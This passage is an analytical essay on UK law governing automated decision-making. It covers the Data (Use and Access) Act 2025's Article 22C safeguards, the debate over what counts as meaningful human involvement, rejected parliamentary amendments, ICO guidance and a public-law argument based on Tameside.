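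Holmes's article about the committee debate, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, shares several passages with the Institute's March briefing and was published first. In the second reading debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones quoted a sentence by the Institute that also appears in the briefing. Most likely, the Institute had given peers a text in autumn 2024 and Holmes drew on it, though the Institute may have borrowed some of his wording afterwards.

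### The minister's answer

On 16 December 2024, Baroness Jones replied to Holmes and Lord Lucas that clause 80 and the wider data protection rules already achieved what the two peers wanted. According to Parallel Parliament, she said organisations had to notify people of automated decision-making, give them meaningful information about its logic and inform them about decisions.

Holmes asked her whether notification would be the same as a personalised response. "My understanding is that it would be," she said, adding that everyone affected would receive their own notification instead of having to find it on a website.

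The minister's statement helps with the Public Law Project's worry about obscure privacy notices, but not with what people are told, because a controller can send each person the same general paragraph. It also carries little legal weight, since courts consult ministers' statements only in limited circumstances and this one was tentative.

Lord Lucas said he had studied clause 80 and failed to find the safeguards she described. He asked her to write to him explaining, using the example of a job application, which provisions determined the response an applicant should expect. She agreed. Neither peer moved his amendment, so the committee did not vote on either.

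The Conservative amendment on AI principles that peers rejected in January 2025 contained a looser version of the idea, "appropriate transparency and explainability".

The Institute and the Public Law Project then asked the Commons committee to require personalised explanations. MPs did not add them, and Article 22C became law with the same four safeguards and none of the details in Amendments 3 to 7. Ministers could still introduce many of those details without a new Act, because Article 22D lets them add safeguards and specify how and when controllers must provide them.

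### The human rights committee's report

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people often do not know AI is being used in a way that affects them, and that gaps in regulation leave some without redress. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Its inquiry began seven months before Article 22C came into force, so some of the evidence may reflect the old rule.

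The committee called for clearer law and stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decision-making, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It also wanted a separate AI Bill with compulsory transparency. It proposed that organisations should have to disclose when they use AI systems with significant effects and give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for" (quoted in Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026).

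The quoted words go further on notice than the Institute's Amendment 3, because they would cover systems that advise a human as well as those that decide alone. They are weaker on explanations than Amendment 4. The rejected applicant would learn that the employer used AI to sift CVs, but not necessarily what had counted against them.

The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline, and that the group has joined others in writing to the Prime Minister about it.

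## What counts as human involvement, and who decides

Suppose a council uses software to recommend who should get emergency help with their rent. An official opens an application, sees that the software recommends refusal, and confirms the refusal eight seconds later without reading the applicant's letter about losing her job.

If that click counts as meaningful human involvement, the decision is not solely automated and the council owes the applicant none of the four Article 22C safeguards. Otherwise it owes her all four, even though the software and the result are the same. The ban on automating decisions that use special category data depends on the same test.

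The council is the first to apply the test, and it does so to its own official. The applicant can't see how long the official spent on her case. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists only one factor, the extent of profiling, which counts against the council here because the decision rested almost entirely on the software's assessment. The Act doesn't specify how much weight profiling should carry, or how much time or knowledge a reviewer needs.

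Some organisations seem not to recognise when their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many employers using automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions" without realising it (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). Thirty employers are too few to show how common the mistake is, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the human involvement test inconsistently.

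### Amendment 1: a competent reviewer

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed an addition to Article 22A that would have defined a human, for the purposes of the test, as a person with "the necessary competence and authority to understand and alter the decision".

This would have helped the applicant if the official was an untrained temp or needed a manager's permission to depart from the software's recommendation. It would have helped less if the official was an experienced housing officer who had the competence and authority to overrule the software but didn't bother, because the applicant would still have had to argue that the click was not "meaningful".

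The ICO's existing guidance dealt with this better. In 2019 the ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. They had to weigh it up, along with all the available input data and other factors. The ICO also wanted reviewers to have the "authority and competence" to go against the recommendation, so Amendment 1 would mainly have moved part of the guidance into law. That would still have been worth doing, because a court has to apply an Act but can depart from guidance.

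The Institute did not tell MPs what it meant by "understand", which could have caused trouble. If a reviewer must understand how the software reached its recommendation, perhaps nobody qualifies when the system has learned its own patterns from data, and every decision based on its recommendations would count as solely automated. Almost anyone qualifies if the reviewer only has to understand what the recommendation is.

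Amendment 1 also applied only to the person involved in the original decision, not to the person who intervenes afterwards at the data subject's request under Article 22C. Yet the Institute's explanation referred to reviewers who "challenge and rectify" automated decisions. The applicant could therefore have asked for human intervention and received another eight-second click. The Act requires meaningful human involvement in a reconsideration when the police have withheld the safeguards, but the general rules contain no such requirement.

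### What the research says about human review

Reviewers may defer to a machine because of automation bias rather than laziness. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) describes this bias as a tendency to treat a computer's output as a short cut instead of looking for information and weighing it. Researchers first identified it in cockpit crews.

The Institute cited *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2022), an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova. They gave online participants a prediction task and let them choose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. About two-thirds of those who had to accept it chose the algorithm, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust it. But human involvement made the decisions less accurate,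 and people were less likely to step in when the recommendation was among the worst.

The Institute told MPs that a human in the loop had made participants "7% more likely to support the use of ADM [automated decision-making]". This describes the result loosely, because the participants were choosing help with a task of their own, not saying whether a council should use software to decide about them. The result is therefore weak evidence about public trust.

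The Institute mentioned the loss of accuracy only in a footnote, to explain why a future government might want to drop human review. The result also weakens the Institute's own case. If reviewers make decisions worse, requiring more human review could lead to more wrong refusals. And if the reviewers' presence makes people more willing to accept a system that has become less accurate, that extra trust is misplaced.

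The Institute could reply that the participants had the authority to change a recommendation but no particular expertise, so the experiment does not show what the competent reviewers described in Amendment 1 would do. A reviewer may also notice things that a prediction task does not measure, such as a letter that nobody entered into the software. That reply is reasonable, but the Institute cited no study in which competent reviewers did better.

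In the joint letter *Data Use and Access Bill*, Marcus and the other signatories quoted a 2022 study's finding that human reviewers experience "a diminished sense of control, responsibility, and moral agency". The study, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and earlier research rather than running an experiment. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security.

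The signatories drew a milder conclusion from this, that human review works only if the reviewer has enough authority and competence. Green wanted public bodies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system, which none of the Institute's amendments would have required.

### Amendments 2, 8 and 9: taking the definitions away from ministers

Amendment 8 would have deleted Article 22D(1) and (2), which let ministers define meaningful human involvement and similarly significant effects by regulation.

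Amendment 9 would have required the ICO to publish guidance on the two terms, with examples, within six months of the Act coming into force. The Institute thought the ICO was best placed to do this because it investigates organisations, talks to industry and follows new technology.

The ICO would not have received the power that ministers lost, although the Institute called the change a transfer of powers. Its guidance would have explained how the regulator interprets the law, but would not have bound courts and controllers as regulations do. With both amendments, the courts would have had the final say on what "meaningful" means. That would have protected people from ministers weakening the test, but it would also have stopped ministers from strengthening it, for instance by ruling out bulk approvals.

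Amendment 2 appears to contain a drafting mistake. It would have deleted the words in Article 22C that oblige controllers to comply with "any regulations under Article 22D(3)". The Institute said those words were "moot" because Amendment 8 changed Article 22D(3), but Amendment 8 removed only paragraphs (1) and (2).

Amendment 2 would have kept paragraph (3) of Article 22D, which lets a minister add safeguards, specify how and when controllers must provide the existing ones, and declare that certain measures are not good enough. A minister could still have made regulations giving the rent applicant a human review within two weeks, for example, but Article 22C would no longer have required the council to comply with them. The amendment would therefore have weakened the part of Article 22D that is most useful to data subjects.

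### Could a minister narrow the safeguards?

The Institute feared that a government would use paragraphs (1) and (2) to waive the restrictions where it was impractical for people to influence a new technology, or where involving them "undermines desired performance". The joint letter's signatories went further, telling MPs that ministers could remove the safeguards "at will".

The Act's wording supports the basic fear. Regulations could define a council's decision as having meaningful human involvement whenever an official has the chance to stop it. The official in the example would then satisfy the test without reading anything, and the applicant would lose the safeguards. This is plausible because section 80 already uses a similar test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or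 influence it.

Under Article 22D(4), regulations "may not amend Article 22C", but this limit applies only to regulations made under paragraph (3). It prevents a minister from removing the right to contest a decision, but not from using paragraph (1) or (2) to reduce the number of decisions that right covers. For the police, regulations can even rewrite the section that contains the definitions.

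Ministers' power to make regulations under Article 22D is limited. Both Houses must approve any regulations, and Lord Vallance told peers that ministers must consult the ICO first. A court could also strike down regulations that went beyond what Parliament had authorised, so the signatories exaggerated when they wrote that the meaning of the terms could be "completely arbitrary".

Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them, and it very rarely rejects them. The signatories' complaint about a lack of "meaningful parliamentary scrutiny" therefore had more basis than the formal procedure suggests. A government with a secure majority could narrow the safeguards if it was prepared to defend doing so in public.

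### The argument in the Lords

Peers had debated much of this on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the Institute briefed MPs. The House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025) contains four amendments on human involvement, and Hansard's *House of Lords* (2025) records Lord Vallance's answers.

| Amendment | What it would have done | Lord Vallance's answer |
|---|---|---|
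| 28 (Lord Clement-Jones) | Applied the safeguards to decisions based "predominantly", not just solely, on automated processing | It would be unclear when the safeguards applied, which might deter useful systems |
| 29 (Lord Clement-Jones) | Removed ministers' power to say when human involvement is meaningful | The law may need further clarification in future |
| 32 (Viscount Camrose, Conservative) | Required human intervention by someone with "sufficient competency and authority" | ICO guidance already requires this |
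| 36 (Lord Clement-Jones) | Made the minister and the ICO define meaningful human involvement within six months, or explain why no definition was needed | What is meaningful depends on the context |

Amendment 28 would have helped the rent applicant most. Her refusal was predominantly automated whether or not the click was meaningful, so she would have had the safeguards in either case. Lord Vallance was right that "predominantly" is vague, but so is the government's own term, "meaningful". Viscount Camrose also opposed the amendment. He preferred a "binary model" in which a decision either has meaningful human involvement or does not. He accepted that this made the definition very important, and he was more sympathetic to Amendment 36.

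Viscount Colville of Culross, who had signed Amendment 36, worried that a government would water down the definition and that human involvement would become a "tick-box exercise". He asked whether the reviewer would need the competence to understand how the decision was made and the authority to respond to it. The Institute put similar requirements into Amendment 1.

Ministers agreed that reviewers should be competent. In a letter of 6 January 2025, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025), Baroness Jones told Viscount Camrose that whoever intervened should be competent and have the power to correct a wrong decision. The disagreement was over whether to put this in the Act. Lord Vallance said the word "meaningful" would prevent rubber-stamping, and that the ICO already expected a reviewer to play an active part and be free to change the decision before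 it took effect.

The weakness in his answer is that it relied on guidance, which ministers could still override with regulations. His answer to Amendment 32 also may not have addressed what the amendment would do, since its place in the list suggests that it would have changed only the rules for the police.

The sponsors did not move any of the four amendments, so peers did not vote on them. Section 80 as enacted contains none of the Institute's Amendments 1, 2, 8 and 9.

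### The promised code and the new guidance

Lord Vallance had told peers that both Houses would have to approve the regulations requiring the ICO's code of practice. UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that ministers instead used the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House objects. The regulations came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026).

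These regulations only require the ICO to write a code. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* explains that ministers made them under section 124A of the Data Protection Act 2018, not Article 22D. Ministers do not appear to have used Article 22D so far, so the redefinition the Institute feared has not happened.

The signatories of the joint letter told MPs that a code "cannot fill holes in the law". Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising correspondence with a parliamentary committee, supports their point by reporting that the code will be non-binding guidance on existing duties. But a code can do more on human involvement than the signatories suggested, because the Act already requires that involvement to be meaningful and controllers lack a detailed account of what that takes. The code may also cover decisions in which a person takes a real part. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's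 New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises any organisation that uses AI to "make or support decisions about people" to start assessing that use now.

The ICO is also updating its ordinary guidance and consulted on a draft between 31 March and 29 May (ICO, 2026). The draft appeared almost eight weeks after controllers had to start following the new rules. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, with the code to follow. Amendment 9 would have set a deadline of August 2026, if its six months ran from when the new rules on automated decisions took effect.

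The Institute has much of the substance it wanted from Amendment 1. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asks whether a person can really affect the outcome before it takes effect, and whether that person has the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. It also repeats that involvement must not be a token gesture. The official's click would probably fail that standard, so the applicant would get her safeguards, provided she or the ICO found out what had happened.

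### What the official knew about the software

Now suppose the official spends 20 minutes on the application, reads the letter and then follows the software's recommendation. The human involvement is meaningful, so Article 22C does not apply, even though the official may not know whether the software works well.

Huq argued in December 2026 that public law can fill this gap. He relied on the 1976 *Tameside* case, in which the education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with plans for comprehensive schools. The education secretary doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but had not checked whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock held that decision-makers must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

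Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. An authority should investigate the system more thoroughly the more it relies on it. On this view, the rent applicant could challenge the refusal on the ground that the council knew too little about its software, even if the official had read her letter carefully.

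This challenge would be hard to win, because courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide how much to inquire and step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The administrative law scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether that standard is strict enough for decisions influenced by AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because information about a system's reliability may be so central that a decision made without it is irrational. He does not cite a court that has applied *Tameside* to an AI system in this way.

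The duty also applies only to public authorities. It would not help a job applicant whom a private employer rejected based on a software recommendation, even if the recruiter knew nothing about how the software worked.
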